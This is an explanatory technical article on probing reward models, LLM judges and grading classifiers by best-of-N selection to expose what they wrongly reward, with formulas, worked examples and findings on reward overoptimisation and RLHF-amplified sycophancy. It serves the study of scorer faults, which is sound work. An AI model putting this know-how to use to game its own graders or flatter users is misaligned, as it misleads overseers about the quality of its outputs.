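# Optimising against reward models and automated graders to find what they wrongly reward

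## What a learned scorer is, and why optimising against it shows what it prefers

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that gives a number or a verdict to an output, usually text from a language model. Developers use scorers because marking every output by hand would take too long and cost too much. The scorer stands in for its target, which is what its makers care about, such as whether an answer is correct or whether an informed person would prefer it.

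No scorer matches its target on every output. A feature is a property that an output either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list or an apology in the first line. If a scorer consistently rates outputs with a feature higher than the target warrants, it has an unintended preference for that feature. "Preference" here refers only to a pattern in the scores.

One way to find these preferences is to generate many outputs, keep the highest-scoring ones, and see which features are more common among them than in the full set. The scorer favours those features, whether or not anyone intended it to. The simplest version, best-of-N, draws N candidates for one prompt from a language model, called the base policy, and keeps the one with the highest score.

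### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model learns from comparisons. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, many thousands of times over. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They then fit the whole network to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

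P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A about an 82% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the data just as well. A reward model's score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

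Annotators mark which response is better but not why, so a reward model can fit their choices by crediting any feature that sets the preferred responses apart. In an example from Liu and his co-authors, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that positions change and the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could credit any of these features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as an illustration. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

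An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses, and in reference-guided scoring, it compares the response with a reference answer. The probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts can also provide a finer score than the verdict alone. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judge models had to reply with a single letter, A or B, and the researchers used the probability each model assigned to each letter to distinguish a near-tie from a clear win.

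A grading classifier learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into fixed classes. For *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, three raters labelled each sampled response as violating or not violating a standard, and MLCommons tuned its evaluator models on the majority label. Adjusting a threshold then made the evaluators more or less conservative, trading false alarms against misses. The training set can be small. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) used 300 labelled pairs of prompts and responses to train a language model so that its probability of answering "Yes" approached the label. Such a classifier bases its verdict on a continuous score, which an optimiser can push upwards like any other score. LLM judges and classifiers that mark outputs, in an evaluation or during training, are both called graders.

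### What accuracy on a test set leaves out

Developers usually evaluate a scorer by its accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with a known correct ranking of outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the scorer must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing would earn 25%. The best model at publication, a reward model from the developer Skywork, averaged 84.1. A reward model's score on the benchmark also correlates strongly with how well best-of-N works when that model picks the response.

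Yet adding redundant spaces between the words of a response often raises the score this same Skywork model gives it, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) report in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A benchmark of ordinary responses will hardly ever contain triple-spaced text, so the error doesn't lower the model's benchmark result.

An optimiser, by contrast, selects whatever scores highest. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 64 candidates per prompt, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the scorer's range for that prompt. An error confined to that top 1% barely changes an average over the whole range, but it can affect half of all selections. In real pools of candidates from several domains with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. Their data would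 not reveal a preference that leaves the share of correct answers unchanged, such as a scorer's preference for the wordier of two correct solutions.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give better evidence, in *Helping or Herding?*, that equally accurate reward models can have different preferences. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. Test accuracy hardly differed. For the largest models on a summarisation task, it averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidates, they picked different winners more than half the time. Sixteen candidates may include several good ones, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either model is wrong. However, reward models from other pretraining runs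 also scored a given model's winners markedly lower than that model did, so those outputs won partly because of preferences peculiar to the model that chose them.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, used each in turn as the ground truth, and optimised a language model against the others. Accuracy predicted the outcome with a rank correlation of about 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Building the test set from the outputs of the model to be optimised did not consistently improve the prediction. The quality of the responses in the test set mattered more than which model had written them.

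Graders have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies to questions about the replying model's own conduct. This grader agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. That figure excludes replies in which the model had misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation. The grader's one systematic weakness was that it still filed these under one of the available answers. When one of them lands in the favourable category, the grader has a blind spot, which is a class of outputs that it rates highly although the target would not. A blind spot is confined to those outputs, whereas an unintended preference can tilt scores slightly across all outputs, including good ones.

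Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure which tracks something well while nobody acts on it will track it less well once people select for high values of the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates are not the best ones. The same text describes a worse variety, in which optimisation goes outside the range where the correlation held. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law, but if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top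 values. The law is useful for finding a scorer's faults, because selecting for high scores collects the outputs that the scorer overrates.

### The probe on a small example

Suppose a quiz company uses an LLM judge to mark short answers from 0 to 10. The marks are meant to reflect only correctness. The numbers that follow are invented.

An examiner takes 100 questions with known answers and has a small language model, the base policy, write eight answers to each. The grader scores all 800. The examiner selects the highest-scoring answer to each question, then counts features in the 100 selected answers and in the 700 others.

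| Feature | Selected | Unselected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 59% |
| Confident wording | 62% | 25% |
| Under ten words | 55% | 38% |

Correct answers became somewhat more common, so the grader does respond to correctness, but confident wording more than doubled. A grader that rewarded only correctness would also favour confident answers if the base policy sounded sure mainly when it was right. The examiner therefore checks the whole pool, where 146 of the 240 confident answers (61%) are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. Confidence is almost unrelated to correctness here, so selecting for correctness alone would do little to increase confident wording.

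The examiner still has to identify which feature the scorer rewards. The selected answers tend to be both confident and short, and these features are hard to separate by counting because hedging adds words. The examiner can separate them by editing the answers. They take 40 answers, half of them wrong, and write each one in two versions that differ by a single word. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", one version is "It is probably Sydney" and the other is "It is definitely Sydney". Both versions give the same wrong answer in the same number of words. Two such versions form a counterfactual pair.

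| Average mark | "probably" | "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Correct answers | 5.9 | 7.2 |

One word adds 1.7 points to a wrong answer and 1.3 to a correct one. When the examiner pads the answers with neutral words without changing the tone, the marks move by only 0.1. So the scorer is rewarding confident tone, and this preference is unintended because the target does not depend on tone. The table also shows that a wrong answer with "definitely" scores higher (6.3) than a correct answer with "probably" (5.9).

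If the company had tested its grader beforehand on pairs of right and wrong answers in matching tone, the grader would probably have passed, because correct answers score higher on average within each column of the table. The test would have missed the fault, which appears only when the wrong answer has the tone the grader prefers and the right answer does not.

The example is invented, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this bias among the known failings of LLM judges, which may score an answer that claims certainty above a hedged answer that is more accurate. Real examinations are messier than this example because the target is seldom a list of known answers, and editing one feature tends to change others.

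### Improving outputs, training a model, examining the scorer

People optimise against scorers for three purposes, and can use the same procedure for each. An operator who wants better answers samples several, sends the user the highest-scoring one and discards the rest. A developer who wants a better model uses the scores as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started, partly because the model may otherwise drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. An examiner wants to learn about the scorer, and so must also keep the lower-scoring outputs to compare with the winners and see what the winners have more of.

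The operator and the developer limit optimisation pressure to avoid the harm an unintended preference can cause, while the examiner applies it on purpose to expose such preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains an early case. The reward model was trained on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, so the researchers expected it to represent human preferences imperfectly. They therefore optimised language models against an earlier version of it to varying degrees and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries.

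The purposes also differ in which errors matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of training that wrong scores have a negligible effect on the result when they fall on outputs the initial policy almost never produces. Some wrong scores speed up training by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs where it would otherwise get stuck. A developer can reasonably leave such errors alone, but an examiner should still report them, because the next base policy, or a person trying to get a high score, may produce those outputs often.

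Studying what scorers wrongly reward is a form of examination, and the other two uses mainly supply evidence for it. Discovering a fault through examination also takes the least work of the three. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer who finds the preference directly in the reward model can repair it before any language model has trained on it.

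## How best-of-N selection magnifies a scorer's preferences

In the quiz example, 30% of all 800 answers had confident wording, but picking the best of eight raised the share to 62% among the selected answers. The size of such an increase depends on how many candidates compete and where the scorer ranks outputs with the feature. A short formula gives the exact relation for best-of-N, so an examiner can work back from the selected outputs to the scorer's ranking.

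The formula assumes that the base policy generates the N outputs for a prompt independently, and that the examiner keeps the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes best-of-N as effectively "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". A larger N means stronger optimisation, and N = 1 is the base policy.

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which samples win. An examiner can therefore compare two scorers that use different scales.

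### From a place in the ranking to a chance of winning

The quantile of an output is the share of the base policy's outputs to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. An output at quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of those outputs. If we assume for now that no two outputs tie, the quantile of a single random draw from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

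The winner's quantile is the largest of N such draws. It is below a value u only if all N draws are, which happens with probability u^N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the whole distribution of best-of-N outputs from this fact. Differentiating u^N gives N·u^(N−1), the factor by which selection multiplies the frequency of outputs at quantile u. The N comes from an output's N chances to be drawn, and u^(N−1) is the probability that the other N−1 draws all score lower.

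With N = 16, the factor is 16 at the very top of the ranking, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. Outputs above the 83rd percentile become more common and all others become rarer. The dividing line is at the 63rd percentile with N = 4 and the 94th with N = 64. An output at the 75th percentile therefore becomes more common with N = 4 but rarer with N = 16, although the scorer hasn't changed. The same rule explains the figure from Gui and colleagues that about half of the winners among 64 candidates come from the top 1% of the range, since 1 − 0.99^64 is 47%.

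### The covariance formula

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a statement about features. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but the theorem holds for any feature:

average of g among winners − average of g under the base policy = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is any bounded numerical property of an output. For a feature, g is 1 if the output has it and 0 if it does not, so the average of g is the feature's rate. U is the output's quantile. Cov is the covariance over the base policy's outputs to one prompt, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when outputs with the feature tend to have large values of U^(N−1). Raising U to the power N−1 shrinks all values except those close to 1, so as N grows, the covariance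 depends more on the highest-ranked outputs.

The proof uses the fact that selection multiplies each output's frequency by N·U^(N−1), so the average of g among winners is the base policy's average of g × N·U^(N−1). Because the winners' probabilities add up to 1, N·U^(N−1) averages 1 under the base policy. Subtracting the base policy's average of g from the winners' average therefore gives the covariance of g and N·U^(N−1), which equals N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

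For a feature with base rate p, the right-hand side becomes

N × p(1−p) × (average of U^(N−1) with the feature − average of U^(N−1) without it)

If the base policy always or never produces the feature on some prompt, p(1−p) is zero and selection cannot change how often the feature appears. To test whether a scorer favours apologies, an examiner therefore needs prompts on which the base policy sometimes, but not always, apologises. The examiner also has to do the calculation separately for each prompt and then average the results. Otherwise a feature that is common on easy prompts, where all scores are high, would look like something the scorer rewards.

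In the quiz example, selection multiplied the frequency of confident answers by about 2.1 on average and the frequency of all other answers by 0.54. The covariance would be the same if the scorer rewarded something that merely accompanied confident wording, so the formula does not replace the edited-pairs test.

### Three features with the same base rate

Suppose three features each occur in 10% of the base policy's outputs, but at different places in the scorer's ranking. The first occurs in every output in the top tenth and in no others. The second is spread evenly over the top half, where one output in five has it. The third occurs only between the 50th and 90th percentiles, where one output in four has it.

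The probability that the winner falls between quantiles a and b is b^N − a^N. Multiplying by the feature's frequency within that band gives its rate among winners:

- top tenth: 1 − 0.9^N
- top half: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^N)
- 50th to 90th percentile: 0.25 × (0.9^N − 0.5^N)

| N | Top tenth | Top half | 50th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
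| 4 | 34.4% | 18.8% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 19.9% | 10.7% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 20.0% | under 0.1% |

As N grows, the first feature comes to dominate the selected outputs. The second nearly doubles in frequency by N = 4 and then levels off without passing 20%, because selection within the top half no longer favours outputs that have it. The third rises to about 15% at N = 3 and N = 4, falls back below its base rate by N = 9, and then almost disappears.

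As N grows, each curve approaches the feature's frequency among the outputs that the scorer rates highest, which is 100%, 20% and zero in the three cases. At small N, the curve reflects the ranking as a whole. An examiner who ran only N = 4 would report that the scorer mildly favours both the second and the third feature, while one who ran only N = 16 would report that it disfavours the third. The examiner therefore has to plot the feature's rate over the full range of N.

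A feature can become rarer at large N even if the scorer rewards it, so a fall does not show that the scorer penalises it. Suppose a polite closing sentence adds half a point to any answer, but the base policy writes it mostly in routine answers and leaves it out of its most detailed ones. If the scorer gives far more points for detail, selection at large N will favour the detailed answers and make the closing sentence rarer.

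Comparing average scores would not have distinguished these cases. Outputs with the second feature stand on average at the 75th percentile and outputs with the third at the 70th, yet by N = 16 one feature is more than four times as common among the winners as the other. At N = 2 the formula contains U to the first power, so the result depends only on the average quantile. Larger N raises U to higher powers, so the result depends increasingly on how the quantiles are spread around that average.

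The average score is still often a useful guide to what selection will favour. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-N with a different base policy, separately for the prompts where agreement had scored higher and for those where correction had. As N grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second, as the averages had predicted. However, these results are for groups of prompts, and would not reveal a single prompt where the trend reversed as N grew. The model that wrote the scored responses was also instructed to agree or correct, and a model told to agree may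 do so more crudely than one that agrees unprompted.

Since g can be any bounded number, it can also be the target, the real quality of an output. The formula then describes how that quality changes in the selected outputs as their score rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways quality can change as selection strengthens: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports improvement followed by decline for standard best-of-N. Telling the four apart requires measuring quality at more than one N.

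### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

Developers more often use a scorer to train a model than to select outputs, and Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for training. The penalty that holds the model near the base policy is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions of outputs differ, divided by β. A larger β therefore means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The policy with the highest average score after subtracting this penalty multiplies the frequency of each output by e^(βr)/Z, where r is the score and Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy. The change in the feature's average is therefore

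Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

This expression has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with e^(βr) in place of U^(N−1). When β is small, it is close to β × Cov(g, r), so the direction of the change depends only on whether outputs with the feature score higher on average than those without it. When β is large, the highest-scoring outputs largely determine its value.

The best-of-N formula uses only the ranks of the scores, whereas the training formula uses their size, so a few outputs with extreme scores can matter much sooner in training. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the direction reverses as training gets stronger. With numbers filled in, half of the base policy's outputs have a feature, and all of them score 1. Of the other half, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10. Outputs with the feature average 1 and the others average 0.1, so light training favours the feature. At β = 0.1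 its rate rises from 50% to 52%. At β = 1 it falls to 1.2%, because the rare outputs that score 10 now outweigh everything else.

With best-of-N on the same outputs, the feature's rate instead climbs to 96% at N = 8, because almost every output with the feature outranks almost every output without it, and the small gap in score makes no difference. The rare high scorers make up 0.5% of outputs, so they usually appear only when N is large. The feature's rate falls below its base rate at N = 139 and below 1% at N = 1,000.

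A best-of-N curve can therefore show that a scorer ranks a feature highly, but not how strongly a training run will amplify it. The theorem for training is also limited because it describes the exact solution of the training problem, which real algorithms only approximate, whereas the best-of-N theorem describes the sampling procedure as it is actually run. In the experiment on sycophancy, a model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from, which matches the direction the theory predicts.

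Best-of-N selection and training give similar output distributions under some conditions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies a mathematical model of sequence generation and shows that the divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the solution of the training problem, divided by output length, goes to zero as outputs grow longer. The total difference can still be noticeable, because the result is per unit of length.

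### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers usually report the strength of optimisation as a KL divergence. For best-of-N, this is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is as a winner than as a single draw. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value for best-of-N is

log N − (N−1)/N

It follows from the factor N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N−1)·log u, and among winners log u averages −1/N.

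OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares KL divergence to a filter on outputs. If someone keeps sampling from the base policy until an output falls into a chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's probability under the base policy. A divergence of k nats therefore corresponds to a filter that lets through a fraction e^-k of outputs.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Filter with the same divergence |
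|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% of outputs pass |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. OpenAI calls this the main limitation of best-of-N. In tasks such as summarisation, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to decline. Matching that by selection would take around 60,000 samples per prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used that many in one experiment, to check a prediction based on data up to N = 1,000.

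Different methods can reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable change in score. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. KL also can't be used to tell how much any one feature has changed. At N = 16, the three features in the table of rates stand at 81%, 20% and 5%, but the divergence is 1.8 nats for all of them. KL is best used as a horizontal axis for best-of-N curves.

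Several early papers stated the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound, and used a two-output example to show how loose it can be. In the example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scorer prefers 1. Even with a very large N, selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing without limit as N increases.

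The error comes from drawing the same output more than once, since a duplicate gives the scorer nothing new to choose from. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. At N = 16 and δ = 0.00001, the error is at most 0.005 nats. To guarantee an error below 0.01 nats at N = 1,000, δ must be about 5 in a billion. Free-text answers of several sentences can meet such conditions because a language model hardly ever writes the same paragraph twice, but one-word answers, multiple-choice letters and samples drawn with little randomness do not.

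Repeated outputs also break the covariance formula, whose proof assumes a single highest-scoring draw. Applied to the two-output model at N = 4, it would put the rate of the preferred answer at 138%, when the true figure is 94%. The exact probability of selecting an output y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, call these the inclusive and the strict quantile. If an answer has a base probability of 30% and the scorer ranks it above another 60% of the draws, it wins 53% of the time at N = 4 (0.9^4 − 0.6^4) and 19% at N = 16. A common answer just below the top thus rises and falls exactly as a feature does when it fills a band of the ranking.

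Different outputs with the same score cause a related problem. Ties are frequent when a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10, and almost unavoidable with a pass/fail grader. If the examiner breaks ties at random, the covariance formula holds again as long as the calculation of U also ranks tied outputs in random order. The KL formula then remains an upper bound. Breaking ties by list position is also harmless if the outputs are listed in the order they were drawn. But if an earlier step sorted the list by length, for example, the tie-break will select for length, and that preference will be wrongly attributed to the scorer.

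### Every N from one batch

*WebGPT* (2021), which presents a model that answers questions using a web browser, describes a way to estimate a whole curve over N from one set of samples per prompt. Running a separate experiment for each point would take more samples, since each estimate at N = 64 would use 64 per prompt. Instead, an examiner draws M outputs once, scores them, and finds the winner in every possible subset of n outputs. Each subset is a valid best-of-n competition, so averaging the winners' feature values over all subsets gives an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) for any n up to M.

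Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the M outputs from lowest to highest score and call their positions i = 1 to M. The output at position i wins a subset of size n if the subset contains it and takes its other n−1 members from the i−1 outputs below. Its share of wins, which serves as its weight, is therefore

C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weights add up to 1, and the estimated feature rate is the sum of the weights of the outputs that have the feature.

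With M = 32 outputs, there are 35,960 subsets of size n = 4. The top output is in 4,495 of them and has the highest score in each, so its weight is 4,495/35,960 = 4/32, or 12.5%. In general, the top output's weight is n/M, the chance that a random subset of n contains it. The second output has a weight of 11.3% and the third 10.2%. The three lowest have zero weight, since any subset of four that includes one of them also includes a higher-scoring output.

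Suppose that three of the 32 outputs open with a compliment to the user, and that they rank first, second and tenth. The plain rate is 3/32, or 9%. At n = 4, their weights are 12.5%, 11.3% and 4.3%, for a total of 28%. At n = 16, the top two weigh 50% and 26% and the tenth almost nothing, for a total of 76%. The examiner can compute these three points and the rest of the curve from the same 32 calls to the scorer.

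The saving is limited because the estimate rests on fewer outputs as n approaches M. At n = 16, the top two of the 32 outputs carry three quarters of the weight, and at n = 32 only the top one counts. One unusual output can then swing the result for its prompt, so estimates at large n need either many prompts or an M several times larger than the largest n of interest. Neighbouring points on the curve also share their data, so one lucky output can raise a whole stretch of it, and the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

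The examiner can average a second scorer's ratings instead of a feature count. *WebGPT* used one reward model to choose the winners and another, trained on separate data, to rate them, and these ratings predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the same estimator for its best-of-N curves.

### Rare features

Best-of-N can only select from outputs that the base policy produces. If a feature occurs in one output in 1,000, the chance that a batch of M samples contains it at least once is 1 − 0.999^M, which is 3% for 32 samples and 98% for 4,096. Best-of-32 will therefore return the feature on only 3% of prompts, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else.

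An examiner who looks for features that dominate the selected outputs will miss a rare one. It is more revealing to compare the feature's rate among the winners with its base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, the base policy will write about 16 examples over 500 prompts with 32 samples each. If the scorer ranks the feature above everything else, nearly all of them will win, so about 16 of the 500 winners, or 3%, will have it. Picking one output at random for each prompt would usually yield one example or none. This increase is close to the largest possible, since best-of-N can never multiply a feature's frequency by more than N. Sixteen examples are enough to notice if someone reads the winners or counts how many have the feature.

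When the preference is at full strength, every example wins and is counted. A weaker preference is harder to detect. If outputs with the feature land somewhere in the top half of the ranking, selection at most doubles their frequency, and the 500 winners will contain about one example. We can distinguish that result from chance only by using more prompts, and rarer features require more of them.

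If a feature occurs once in a million outputs, 4,096 samples for a prompt have only a 0.4% chance of containing an example. The redundant spaces that raise scores from the Skywork reward model are a likely example of such a rare feature, since language models seldom write triple-spaced text unless asked to. Best-of-N with an ordinary base policy would probably miss this preference at any practical N. An examiner can still find it by changing the base policy, for example with an instruction to vary the layout, so that the extra spaces occur often enough for the scorer to rank them.

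## Deciding that a preference is unintended

Selection shows which features a scorer rates highly, but not whether those ratings are right. If best-of-16 doubles the share of answers with numbered steps, the scorer may be overrating numbered steps, or the steps may make the answers better. An examiner can tell which by using a reference judgement, a second assessment of the same outputs that stands in for what the scorer is meant to measure. The preference is unintended if outputs with the feature score higher than outputs without it that are equally good by the reference judgement. The verdict also depends on what the makers wanted, since a preference for short replies is a fault in a scorer meant to measure thoroughness but not in one meant to measure concision.

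In the quiz example, the answer key was the reference. Most targets have no answer key, and every substitute makes errors. If the scorer and the reference overrate the same outputs, the comparison shows no difference and the examiner wrongly concludes that the scorer is sound. A good reference is therefore accurate and independent, meaning that it errs on different outputs from the scorer.

### The available references

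| Reference | Cost | Errors it may share with the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| People | Highest | Those a reward model learned from its annotators |
| Verified answers | Low once a key or test exists | Very few, but they cover only what someone can check |
| A larger "gold" reward model | One model call per output | Those common to reward models |
| A stronger LLM judge | One call per output, at a higher price | Many, if the scorer is also a strong language model |
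| The same scorer, prompted to correct one fault | One more call to the scorer | Nearly all except that fault |

Human ratings are the natural reference when the target is what people prefer, but raters often disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared each rater's scores with the rounded average of their colleagues' ratings on six sets of texts. Exact agreement ranged from 51% on essays by language learners to 73% on one set of chatbot replies. Careful training helps. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters marked each item, and their accuracy averaged 91% on a subset that more experienced annotators had also labelled. All three raters agreed 81% of the time.

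Having more raters mark each item reduces random disagreement but does not remove errors the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state as they work systematically distort the labels, and that the reward model learns this distortion. If similar raters working under similar conditions later supply the reference, comparing the reward model with it will not reveal the distortion.

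For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons in several ways and found that a language model guided by human labels on similar examples agreed with the verified labels more often than people or unguided models did. They also separated controversial comparisons from uncontroversial ones, and they question whether a single reward model can capture the full range of human preferences. When informed people disagree about a feature, an examiner can't call the scorer simply wrong, but can report whose preference it departs from.

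A corrected version of the scorer is the least independent reference. An examiner who suspects sycophancy can prompt the scorer to favour truthful answers and use this "non-sycophantic" version as the reference. The lack of independence is useful here because the two versions are otherwise almost the same, so a difference between their scores points to sycophancy. The method works only if the examiner already suspects the fault and the prompt corrects it.

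### How independent is a stronger judge?

A stronger language model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a convenient reference because it can assess any text and costs little. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch report, 5,003 verdicts from each of three inexpensive LLM judges cost about $2 to $20. But strong models tend to make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model chose correctly in 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on 0.64% of them if they were independent, and on 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. If one were the scorer and the other the reference, the reference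 would repeat about 60% of the scorer's errors and could reveal only the other 40%.

Strong judges are much better at checking weak scorers. The average error correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. The leading models were right on about 89% of pairs and the small ones on about 66%, so a leading model would repeat roughly 14% of a small model's errors, compared with 11% if errors were independent. This advantage does not hold in every subject. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged only 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60.

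Choosing a reference from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also find higher correlations among accurate models, but in their data leading judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Retraining the scorer also gives only partial independence, since two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

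Judges built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial grading classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Where Jev was most confident but the human labels contradicted it, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Part of this agreement may reflect a difference in convention, because Jev and the LLM judges mostly gave lower marks than the human raters. An examiner who uses an LLM judge as the reference would not notice that strictness, though one who uses people would report it as a fault.

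Adding judges helps less than it would if their votes were independent. In the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues, ten small judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Counting each vote as a separate observation can therefore make a chance difference look significant. This happened in 28% of the samples from the worst-affected category of response pairs, but in at most 2% for two other categories. An examiner can avoid the problem by treating each pair of responses as one observation.

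### The 2022 measurement with a gold model

Overoptimisation means selecting or training so hard on a scorer that its score keeps rising while what the scorer is meant to measure stalls or falls. Measuring overoptimisation requires reference judgements at many strengths of selection, and the differences can be small, so human labels would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model instead of people to provide the reference judgements.

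This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned only from the gold model's labels, so the gold score is their target by construction.

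The researchers then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score minus the base policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β.

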